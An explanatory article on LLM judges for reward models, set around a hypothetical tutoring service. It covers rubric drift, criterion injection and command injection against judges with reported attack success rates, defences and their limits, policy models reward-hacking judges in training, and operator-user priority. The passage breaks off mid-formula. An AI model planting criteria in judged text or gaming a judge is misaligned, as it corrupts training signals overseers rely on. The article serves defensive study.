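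The replies should also vary in style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

The company should then compare the old and new rubrics case by case. Suppose 60 verdicts change across 500 pairs of replies. If running the old rubric twice changes 20, the edit probably accounts for about 40 of the 60. The company should also check the direction of the changes. If 50 of the 60 now favour the shorter reply, chance is very unlikely to explain this, because random changes would split about evenly. This comparison needs no correct labels, so the company can run it on kinds of cases nobody has labelled.

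Somebody still has to read the changed verdicts, because drift and a deliberate change of policy can produce the same numbers. If the company had decided that a bare refusal was best, agreement with the old human preferences would fall in the same way. For a major edit, the company could also train a small model on labels from each version of the criteria and compare the models' answers, since the harmlessness models got worse even where the judge's accuracy had improved.

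The company needs to record who proposed and approved each edit, the exact change, the reason, the judge model, and which test cases the editor had seen. The record should include rejected drafts, because choosing among 30 drafts can shift the judge's verdicts in ways the final wording doesn't explain. The record should stay out of the judge's prompt. When Weng and colleagues added details such as version numbers and review notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the judges' verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of those changes were ordinary inconsistency.

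The company should also record which version of the rubric produced each training label. If it discovers drift after training, restoring the old rubric corrects only future scores. To repair the tutor, the company has to find and replace the labels from the edited rubric, then retrain it.

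## What if the judged text brings its own criteria?

The company's record of rubric edits won't show criteria that reach the judge inside the text it scores. Suppose a pupil pastes in a worksheet that includes 3x + 5 = 20. At the bottom, the publisher has added a note telling markers that a full-mark solution gives the value of x. One of the sampled replies quotes the whole worksheet and then gives the answer. The company's rubric penalises giving the answer, but the judge's input now also includes the publisher's description of a good solution, and the publisher had no authority to write criteria for the company.

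Criterion injection means putting evaluation criteria in text that the judge should only evaluate. The publisher did it by accident, but someone who wants a higher score can do it deliberately. Unlike the edits that caused preference drift, it requires no permission to change the rubric.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model judge receives the criteria, the prompt and the response as one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that it processes, although the notation $S(P, Q, X)$ lists them as separate inputs. A heading such as "Response to be judged" helps the model tell them apart, but the heading is also part of that sequence. OpenAI's graders worked this way.

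Injected text can influence the verdict through a command or a criterion. A command specifies which verdict to give, such as the top score, while a criterion specifies what to look for, such as that only one feature counts, and leaves the verdict to the judge.

A command to return a particular result conflicts with the operator's request for an assessment, but an injected criterion is compatible with it. A judge that adopts the worksheet's note still assesses the reply, returns a score in the right format and can explain that score, so a defence that checks whether the judge has abandoned its task will not detect the injection.

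### The Criteria Attack

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, tested this difference on five open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20B. "Reasoning hijacking" is their term for an attack that leaves the task unchanged and commands no particular answer, yet changes the answer. Their version, the Criteria Attack, adds false criteria to the text that a model is classifying. The models had to identify spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. The team measured

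$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{items classified correctly at first but wrongly after the attack}}{\text{items classified correctly at first}}$$

so a model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

The table compares the Criteria Attack with an attack that combines several kinds of injected command. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, first with no defence, then with a warning added to the model's instructions.

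| Model | Task | Combined commands | Injected criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Spam | 100.0 → 64.2 | 92.7 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Toxic comments | 55.2 → 7.5 | 89.9 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative reviews | 13.8 → 1.8 | 78.2 → 77.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Spam | 100.0 → 67.8 | 96.1 → 96.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Toxic comments | 100.0 → 25.6 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Negative reviews | 100.0 → 1.6 | 93.9 → 94.4 |

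The warning greatly weakened the commands but hardly affected the criteria. However, Topic Attack, a command attack about twice as long as the Criteria Attack, succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-4B in all three tasks, with or without the warning. On Gemma-3-27B, the warning cut Topic Attack's success on reviews from 99.9% to 45.6%.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that the models were still doing their original task by giving Gemma-3-27B extra instructions, such as returning its answer in a particular data format. It followed the format instruction 98% of the time under the Criteria Attack but no more than 49% of the time under any of the command attacks. An operator who checks only the output's format would therefore notice most of the command attacks but almost none of the Criteria Attacks.

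These results depended partly on a false argument, also in the injected text, that applied the criteria and reached the wrong answer. Without that argument, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 92.7% to 59.2% for spam and from 78.2% to 35.3% for reviews. A bare criterion, like the worksheet's note, is probably much less persuasive than the main figures suggest.

Across models and tasks, the attack tended to work better where the model was more accurate without the attack (a correlation of 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models classify easy cases by simple cues, which a different cue can replace.

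However, these were classifiers choosing between two labels, not reward models with rubrics. A detailed rubric already defines a good reply, so a false definition in the judged text may have less influence. But a rubric judge is designed to apply criteria from its prompt, so it may also be more likely to adopt criteria from the judged text. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Attacks on judges

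Studies of judges have focused on commands and on text optimised to change a verdict. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, describe the usual attacker as an authorised author, such as a student submitting an exam answer. This attacker controls the submission but can't change the judge's prompt or see competing answers. Digital signatures offer no protection, since the text comes from the person who submitted it.

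The most effective of the 15 attacks the team tried, which also combined several kinds of command, succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored translations one at a time and 51.1% when they compared two. But in the first test, an attack counted as successful if the judge's score rose even slightly more than an automatic measure of the answer's quality. That includes cases where the score didn't change but the quality measure fell, as it may when an attacker adds irrelevant text. The second figure includes pairs that the judge would have got wrong without an attack.

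Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) used better controls in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*. They added text to one of two answers and counted how often two small judges (3 billion parameters each) switched to that answer. Random text changed 1.2% to 1.5% of verdicts, and plain commands changed about 5%. Text optimised to influence the judge's explanation changed 15% to 17%, and text optimised directly on the verdict changed 31% to 32%. This kind of optimisation requires access to the judge's output probabilities, which a pupil or a worksheet publisher normally doesn't have.

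Success rates vary greatly between studies. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 works, reports that an optimised attack called JudgeDeceiver had average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models. On the two small judges that Maloyan and colleagues tested, its success rates were only 23% to 24%. A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of attack, judge, prompt and measure, and an operator can't assume it will hold for a different judge.

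The prompt template strongly affects how often a judge fails under attack. Al Masoud and colleagues put the effect at up to 40 percentage points, based on an earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues. The current version contains larger gaps. Under one attack, Llama-3.1-8B failed 6.7% of comparisons with a plain template and 73.3% with one from Google. Mistral-7B failed 37.5% with the plain template and 96.3% with the Arena-Hard template, while Llama didn't fail at all with Arena-Hard. No template was safest for every judge, so the company has to test its own prompt on its own judge.

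When judges compared answers, three of the attacks succeeded 70% to 74% of the time on summaries of text or code, but 28% to 31% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to clearer standards of correctness. A tutoring judge might therefore be harder to mislead about whether x is 5 than about whether a reply is encouraging.

The review also reports that some short phrases raise the score of whichever answer contains them, and that judges are more vulnerable to these phrases when they score one answer than when they compare two. An injected criterion could work differently in a comparison, because the judge may apply it to both answers. If one reply quotes the worksheet's note, the judge could mark down the other reply for leaving out the value of x.

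### Tests on leading models

The best test of strong judges is *This is an Excellent Paper*, by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2026). They put commands asking for full marks into 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. Each command was either a sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o mini then graded the papers on five criteria worth two points each.

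Across roughly 40,000 gradings, the commands raised the scores the three leading models gave by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost unaffected, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long command came at the beginning or middle of a professional paper. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, so an operator who chooses a cheap judge may be taking a much larger risk.

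These results seem to conflict with the average attack success rate of 82.8% that Li and colleagues report for GPT-5, but their measure counts very small changes as successes. GPT-5's average shift was equivalent to about 1.2 points out of ten, even with an adjustment for quality that can turn an unchanged score into a success. The studies also used different tasks and attacks. Together they suggest that attacks can often move a strong judge's score slightly but seldom far. But a capable model isn't necessarily safe. The average shift for gpt-oss-120B was about 2.6 points, and one attack produced a shift of 8.6.

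Newer models may resist commands better still. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. That benchmark tests agents, which carry out tasks, rather than judges. Wanjura and colleagues didn't test injected criteria either, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. Good resistance to commands is therefore weak evidence of resistance to injected criteria, since the same defence worked so differently against the two in the Criteria Attack experiments.

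### What each defence assumes

The simplest defences change the judge's prompt. They mark the start and end of the judged text with delimiters, repeat the instructions after it (a "sandwich"), or add a warning to disregard any instructions inside it. All three rely on the judge not being influenced by text it can identify as untrusted.

Li and colleagues tested these and five other defences on translations. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time in most comparisons. The last column shows how each defence affected honest users. For detectors, it gives the share of honest submissions accepted, and for the other defences, it shows how well they preserved ordinary scores.

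| Defence | Attack success (%) | Ordinary judging preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Sandwich | 63.8 | 92.2 |
| Warning | 61.8 | 93.0 |
| Structured format | 59.8 | 84.1 |
| Detector: another language model | 27.3 | 66.7 |
| Detector: improbable text | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Detector: improbable passages | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8 | 29.7 |

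The first three defences did not reduce attacks here, though the warning had worked well against commands in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The defences that did reduce attacks also made ordinary judging worse. Even the language-model detector, which had the best overall balance, rejected a third of honest submissions.

**Separate channels and training.** The structured format in the table is based on StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels. The full method also trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one. Both are designed for cases where the danger is an unauthorised instruction.

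Against StruQ, the Criteria Attack succeeded on 47% to 59% of items, depending on the task, while the combined commands succeeded on no more than 18%. SecAlign held the Criteria Attack to 15% on toxic comments and 23% on reviews, but the attack still succeeded 55% of the time on spam. Topic Attack succeeded 85% of the time on spam, so commands can also get past this training. A judge can't ignore the data channel, because it has to read a reply closely to score it. It would need to learn that the reply's own statements about quality have no authority, even when they are sensible.

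A detector can look for the language of commands, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attacks through content and context lack it. The paper recommends checking whether several models reach consistent verdicts instead. A filter for anything that resembles a criterion would catch the worksheet's note, but also a pupil's question about how examiners award marks. Optimised text can also evade detectors. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, three detectors missed 40% to 100% of JudgeDeceiver's injections.

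Looking inside the model may work better. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention a model paid to its original instructions while it processed the text. Attention fell less under the Criteria Attack than under commands, but enough to distinguish the attacked text from clean text. To use this method, an operator needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a rented judge usually doesn't provide.

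The operator also can't expect the judge to report an attack. In the Wharton tests, the leading models mostly resisted the injected command but mentioned it in only 1.4% of gradings. A human reviewer may not see the command either, because an author can hide text in a file. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models read white text from PDF files but couldn't see it in screenshots of two of the files. Giving the judge only what a person would see could keep hidden text from reaching it, but wouldn't affect a visible marking note.

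**Panels.** A panel assumes that its judges make different mistakes. If an injection fools each of seven judges independently with probability $p$, it wins a majority vote with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.3, this is about 0.13. When $p$ is 0.6, it is 0.71, so the vote does worse than a single judge. If the same text always fools the same judges together, their errors are not independent, and extra judges add little.

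Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a study by Maloyan and Namiot in which panels of seven varied models cut attack success to between 10% and 19%, the best result of any defence tested. But attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another 50% to 63% of the time, so a panel of similar models would probably do less well. The study also didn't test injected criteria, and a plausible false criterion could mislead all seven models in the same way.

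An operator can also set the criteria and their weights before the judge reads any reply. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a training design that does this. Each criterion lists required elements and a verification method, and the judge scores each one separately against a source passage that the policy model never sees. The design is meant to improve reasoning, and its resistance to injection has not yet been tested.

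In the tutoring service, such a design would stop the worksheet's note from becoming a fourth criterion, because the program that adds up the scores would not count it. The note could still change how the judge applies the existing three. Under the original weights, the ban counts for half the total, and a reply that gives the complete solution scores 0.2. If the note leads the judge to decide that stating x doesn't break the ban, the score rises to 0.7, still below the 1.0 for Reply A, which only asks a question. If the note leads the judge to pass the reply on all three criteria, it scores 1.0. Fixed criteria therefore limit the damage only if an injection affects some verdicts and not others.

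A fixed list also requires the company to say in advance whose words count as criteria. The list doesn't rank a teacher's wishes against the company's, because both legitimately belong on it.

### When training rewards the injection

A student has to think of a command before injecting it, but a policy model in training can learn to inject one after producing something similar by chance and scoring well. In the tutoring service, for example, replies that quote the marking note might score slightly better. The tutor could then learn to quote such notes whenever it finds them, even though nobody planned an attack.

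Policy models have already found other weaknesses in judges this way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run that collapsed when the policy model learned to write brief openings with no reasoning after them, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy model fooled a small judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. A penalty for moving away from the starting model largely prevented this, as did a method that steers training away from solutions where small weight changes greatly alter the reward.

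*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a model whose headings and bullet points misled its judge, GPT-4o. The judge marked 31.3% of the model's answers to a set of factual questions correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. This happened in one of 16 runs and didn't recur after Su adopted a shorter judge prompt, although something so rare might not have recurred anyway. None of these models injected a criterion.

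Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a policy model would exploit first. They used 14 known patterns, including instructions to the grader, fake system messages and nearly empty answers. For each pattern, they calculated its exposure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of responses that show the pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92 undeserved rewards per step. In the main experiments, no pattern with a lower exposure took hold.

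The policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems with one of seven judges. It exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A list of attacks that fool a judge therefore doesn't show which ones the policy model will exploit during training, since it may rarely or never produce some of them.

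Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy model's earlier training data. Before planting, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Even with planting, the model didn't always learn outright injection. A fake system message was one of the two planted patterns in two runs and was predicted to win out in a third, but in all three the model learned to claim without support that its answer was correct. The results come from one small model, and a larger one might produce injections more often because it writes more varied text.

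Difficulty also mattered. The policy model exploited the judge only on hard problems, because its training compared each response with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A response gets 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.72 if it is one of five. An injection is therefore rewarded most when honest attempts usually fail. For the tutoring company, this may happen on the questions where pupils most need a good reply.

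Blocking a known pattern may only lead the policy model to find another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had succeeded in a run, the policy model switched to a different one, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 training steps later than before. Similarly, if a detector catches only some wordings of an injection, the policy model could learn the ones it misses.

The company can check for the problem before training by sampling a few thousand replies from the policy model. It can count how many contain statements about how to judge them, then remove those statements and see how much the scores fall. It should repeat the check during training, because exposure to the problem changes as the policy model does. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted a common pattern and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of those runs, the common pattern took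 hold first, but the rarer one had replaced it by the end.

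## Whose criteria prevail when user and operator clash?

The company and its teachers, unlike the worksheet's publisher, both have the right to set criteria for the tutoring service, and they can disagree openly. Suppose the company worries about pupils giving up and adds the criterion "A pupil who is stuck can carry on after reading the reply." One teacher, whose class waits to be shown everything, keeps the criterion "Leave every step of the working to the pupil." For the pupil stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, the teacher's criterion favors Reply A, which only asks how to get rid of the 5, while the company's favors Reply B, which subtracts the 5 and asks for the next step.

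Chatbots usually handle conflicts between users and operators with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. AI companies wrote these hierarchies for assistants that carry out requests, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a reward model, which judges responses.

### Two published orders of authority

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "developer" here is a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, so the tutoring company would be one.

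Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The six-level hierarchy described more fully in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) should therefore still hold.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Root |
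| Developer | The company that builds the product | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product | All the levels above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any developer or user, even by implication |
| No authority | Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages | These have no force unless a higher instruction gives them some |

An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher-level instruction. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message takes precedence.

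The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also puts operators above users, but less strictly. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. When the two genuinely conflict, Claude generally sides with the operator. The operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. For example, whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

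### What the orders mean for a judge

A judge needs one ranking of whose criteria it should follow and another of whose instructions the chatbot should have followed in the conversation being judged, which has its own operator and user. The system prompt in that conversation (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot) is material for the judge to evaluate and has no authority over it. But the judge still has to take into account that the chatbot should have given the system prompt priority over the user's request. Whoever runs the judge can supply this as a criterion, such as "Where the two conflict, reward the reply that follows the system prompt."

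The first order is harder to apply than it looks, because under the Model Spec an instruction gets its authority from the message that carries it. If the company's software sends the teacher's criterion as a user message, the company's criteria outrank it. If the software pastes both into one developer message, they have the same rank, and the rule about later messages doesn't settle which prevails. If it puts the teacher's criterion in quotation marks, the criterion may have no authority. An engineer who picks a layout for convenience could settle the dispute between company and teacher without noticing.

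OpenAI tells the model in its Spec to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That fallback doesn't suit a reward model either. An assistant can decline to act, but a score of zero trains the policy model to avoid the reply, and a middling score also affects its training. The closest equivalent to inaction is to leave the reply out of training.

Anthropic's constitution addresses a case closer to that of a judge. Claude should evaluate other models as instructed, without special leniency, even towards its own copies. When Claude helps to build a model, it should shape that model only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them, not its own views about what training should aim for. These rules bar a Claude judge from adding its own values, but they don't settle how to divide points between the teacher's criterion and the company's.

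### Do judges keep the order?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 sets of instructions, 247 of which included a system prompt that should take priority over the user. Each set came with about seven replies from a single model. Human annotators checked every reply against every requirement, and the team kept a preference for one reply over another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. The team scored judges by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a judge with a score of $\tau$ ordered a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly.

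The judges ranked replies in two ways. They either compared whole replies or checked each reply against a list of requirements drawn up beforehand.

| Judge | Single request, whole replies | System prompt, whole replies | System prompt, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.410 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.208 | 0.415 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.189 | 0.409 |
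| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.098 | −0.062 | 0.296 |

All five judges did worse on whole replies when a system prompt was involved. GLM-4.6 ordered about 59% of pairs correctly, down from about 68%. Failure to prioritize the system prompt explains only part of the drop, since longer conversations without one were also harder for most judges. But Wen and colleagues did trace an unexpected dip in short conversations with few requirements to this failure.

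The team prints two such conflicts in full. In one, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks about why Algiers is the best place for a holiday. GPT-5-mini preferred the reply that obeyed the user, and its explanation did not mention the system prompt. Three judges assessed both conflicts, and five of their six verdicts favoured the user. The team picked these examples to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

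Gemini 3 Flash gave the sixth verdict, which favoured the system prompt about Algiers on the ground that system prompts usually rank highest. In the other conflict, over the format of a blog post, it identified every contradiction and favoured the user, because following the latest request seemed more useful. The model therefore applied two different orders of authority, each with a reasonable defence.

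The checklist improved every judge in the table on the conversations with system prompts. The two printed cases suggest that it helped by settling conflicts between user and operator in advance. Both checklists contain only the system prompt's requirements, so whoever wrote them had already decided that the operator's criteria prevail. The tutoring company could do the same by resolving conflicts with teachers before it sends the judge any criteria.

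### What makes an instruction win

A system prompt comes before the user's message, arrives in a special role, and often carries a label such as "operator policy". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests these differences separately by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing how it reaches the model. Its 1,080 scenarios contain instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. The study covered 14 open models, most of them run both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies.

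When two conflicting instructions shared a message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. An operator's policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen configuration, but OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed it when they acted. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, the system role even seemed to weaken an instruction. In all 26 configurations, the same text won more often as a labelled user message than as a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

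Stating the priorities explicitly helped some models. When each instruction had a number and the lower number took precedence, Qwen3.5-9B followed this rule 73% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. But even with only two priority levels, the data rule out 95% reliability for every model tested. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

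Laddha and colleagues tested models that carry out instructions, and a judge weighing criteria may behave differently. But order mattered most in their tests within a single message, and operators often send a judge the whole rubric in one message. The tutoring company can test whether order affects its judge by listing the teacher's criteria before its own, then after, and counting the verdicts that change. If many verdicts change, the order of the criteria is deciding disputes that the company thought its policy had decided.

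Stronger models follow the order of priority better, but unevenly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Some users asked openly for something the system prompt forbade. Others did so in passing, for example by requesting "a couple of examples" when the system prompt had banned the word "example". Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6% of the time, and the user against instructions in a tool's output 69.6% of the time.

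Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions, such as a forbidden tool call, more reliably than instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. A judge only writes a verdict, so the weaker kind of resistance is probably the relevant one. Even the best configuration, at 97.8%, would fail in about 22 of every 1,000 conflicts, and a policy model could learn from those failures if they all favoured the same sort of reply.

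### Weights and floors

The company can take the decision away from the judge by asking for two scores and combining them itself. Say the judge gives Reply A 3 out of 10 on the company's criteria and 9 on the teacher's, and gives Reply B 8 and 6. With equal weights, Reply B wins by 14 to 12. Doubling the teacher's weight gives Reply A 3 + 18 = 21 and Reply B 8 + 12 = 20, so Reply A wins. If the teacher's weight is $w$ and the company's is 1, Reply A wins whenever

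$$3 + 9w > 8 + 6w, \quad \text{so} \quad w > \tfrac{5}{3}$$

The third method is to set a floor. If a reply needs at least 5 on the company's criteria to be eligible, Reply A is ruled out, however heavily the teacher's criteria are weighted. The Model Spec has a similar mix, which OpenAI described in March 2026 as a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

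A floor leaves more room for compromise than strict priority, which would compare replies on the company's score first and use the teacher's only to break ties. Reply D ("What undoes adding 5? Try it on both sides and tell me what you get.") scores 7 on the company's criteria and 10 on the teacher's. Strict priority picks Reply B, which scores 8 on the company's criteria, despite the teacher's strong preference for Reply D. With a floor and equal weights, Reply D clears the minimum and wins on total score, 17 to 14.

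It can also leave the policy model with nothing to learn. If every reply sampled for a prompt falls below 5 and gets zero, no reply beats another. The company could avoid this with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} o + w\,u & \text{if } o \ge 5 \\ o - 5 & \text{if } o < 5 \end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the score on the company's criteria, $u$ the score on the teacher's, and neither $u$ nor $w$ is ever negative. Replies below the floor get a negative reward, which shrinks as they approach it. Replies at or above the floor get at least 5. A failing reply can therefore never beat a passing one, however much the teacher likes it, but the policy model still learns which failures are closer to acceptable.

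Reply A's score of 3 is still open to dispute, because whether its question lets a stuck pupil carry on is a matter of interpretation. With a 5, Reply A would be eligible and would tie with Reply B at 14 under equal weights. With a 6, it would win 15 to 14. Near the floor, a judge's ordinary inconsistency can also decide the outcome, since the same reply might score 4 on one run and be banned, then score 5 on the next and be eligible. Averaging several scores would reduce this inconsistency but wouldn't settle how to interpret the criterion.

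### Deciding whether two criteria conflict

Legal systems have long had to rank texts by different authors. Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, a doctrine called preemption. Much of the litigation over preemption is about whether the two laws conflict at all.

One test is whether anyone can obey both rules. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), Florida avocados that met the federal maturity standard could still fail California's, which required at least 8% oil. The Supreme Court held that federal law did not displace California's rule, because growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

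Under another test, the lower law gives way if it obstructs the purpose of the higher one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, and an injured driver sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Honda could have fitted one and still obeyed the federal rules, but the Court blocked the claim because regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules with much the same structure let carmakers choose between two kinds of seat belt. The Court allowed a similar claim because preserving that choice had not been an important aim of the regulators.

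Suppose the company's rubric includes the criterion "The reply shows at most one completed step of working", and the teacher wants none shown. A reply that shows no steps satisfies both, so by the first test there is no conflict and the teacher's stricter criterion stands. But if the company allows one step so that stuck pupils get some help, the teacher's criterion defeats that aim. The words "at most one" are consistent with that aim, but also with only wanting to limit how much working is shown.

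The Model Spec adopts something like both tests, because it covers both the letter and the implied intent. This gives the operator more protection, since the criterion "Show every step of the working except the last" obeys the wording of the company's ban on giving answers but violates its intent. It also gives the model more room to find conflicts that the operator wouldn't recognise. The October 2026 version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against both following instructions only literally and deciding privately what somebody "really" wants. An assistant that is unsure can stop and ask, but a judge can't sensibly do so tens of thousands of times in a training run. The company therefore has to answer beforehand, by marking each of its criteria as a minimum that teachers may tighten, a maximum that they may relax, or a subject on which only the company may write.

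A judge may still fail to apply the ranking because it finds no conflict between the criteria, as GPT-6.1-sol did with criteria that four people agreed were opposed. The company should therefore ask for the judge's finding on whether a conflict exists separately from its scores, so that someone can check it.

### What each side can claim

The teacher probably knows the class better than the company does. A question that helps one pupil may discourage another, and the company can't see which pupils have learned to wait for help. Reasonable teachers also disagree about how to teach, and a service that lets each of them set criteria doesn't have to choose one theory for everybody. The Model Spec gives users' autonomy similar weight. It places as many of its instructions as possible at the lowest level, where users can change them without explicitly saying so, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

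The company is better placed to answer for the result. Parents will complain to it if the tutor harms a child, and only the company can compare scores across thousands of classes, test a change before release and withdraw one that goes wrong. A teacher may sincerely want something unsafe, and someone claiming to be a teacher may be using a pupil's login. OpenAI points out that a model often can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

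OpenAI also defends giving developers wide latitude by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That argument is weak here because the school usually buys the service, so the pupil, and perhaps the teacher, cannot switch. Even the school sees only the finished tutor and may never learn which criteria were used to train it. The company's interests may also differ from the pupil's, for example if it profits from longer sessions.

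How much weight a teacher's criterion deserves depends on how the company uses the scores. If it uses them only to choose which reply to send, the criterion affects only that teacher's own pupils, and the teacher's knowledge of the class is a good reason to follow it. If it uses them to train the shared model, the criterion also affects pupils whose teachers disagree with it. A single weight for both uses would therefore give teachers either too little say over their own lessons or too much over other teachers' lessons. The company could instead give teachers' criteria a large weight in selection and a small one in training, or train on a teacher's criterion only for conversations that the finished tutor will recognise as that teacher's.

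Pupils write no criteria but have the most at stake. The company could protect them with a second set of minimum rules that binds both teachers and itself, for instance that a reply never humiliates a pupil or hides that it can't help. Anthropic's short list of things that operators can't do to users protects users in a similar way.

### When should a judge refuse a criterion?

Some criteria should be rejected no matter who writes them. If a judge is bound by OpenAI's root-level rules, no operator or user can authorise it to reward instructions for building a biological weapon. Either side can also write less serious criteria that should be rejected. A company might want the tutor to keep tired pupils talking, or a teacher might want it to mock wrong answers.

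The text of a criterion often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Rewarding replies that meet the criterion "The reply explains how to make the weapon" would be terrible, but penalising them would be sensible. If the judge checks one criterion at a time and a separate program applies the weights, the judge isn't shown whether the weight is positive or negative. A judge that refused every criterion of this kind would make it harder to train models to be safe. It is better for the company to refuse harmful uses when it approves criteria and weights together, with the judge as a second safeguard.

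Telling a judge to be stricter may not make it more discerning. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 chat models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

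$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

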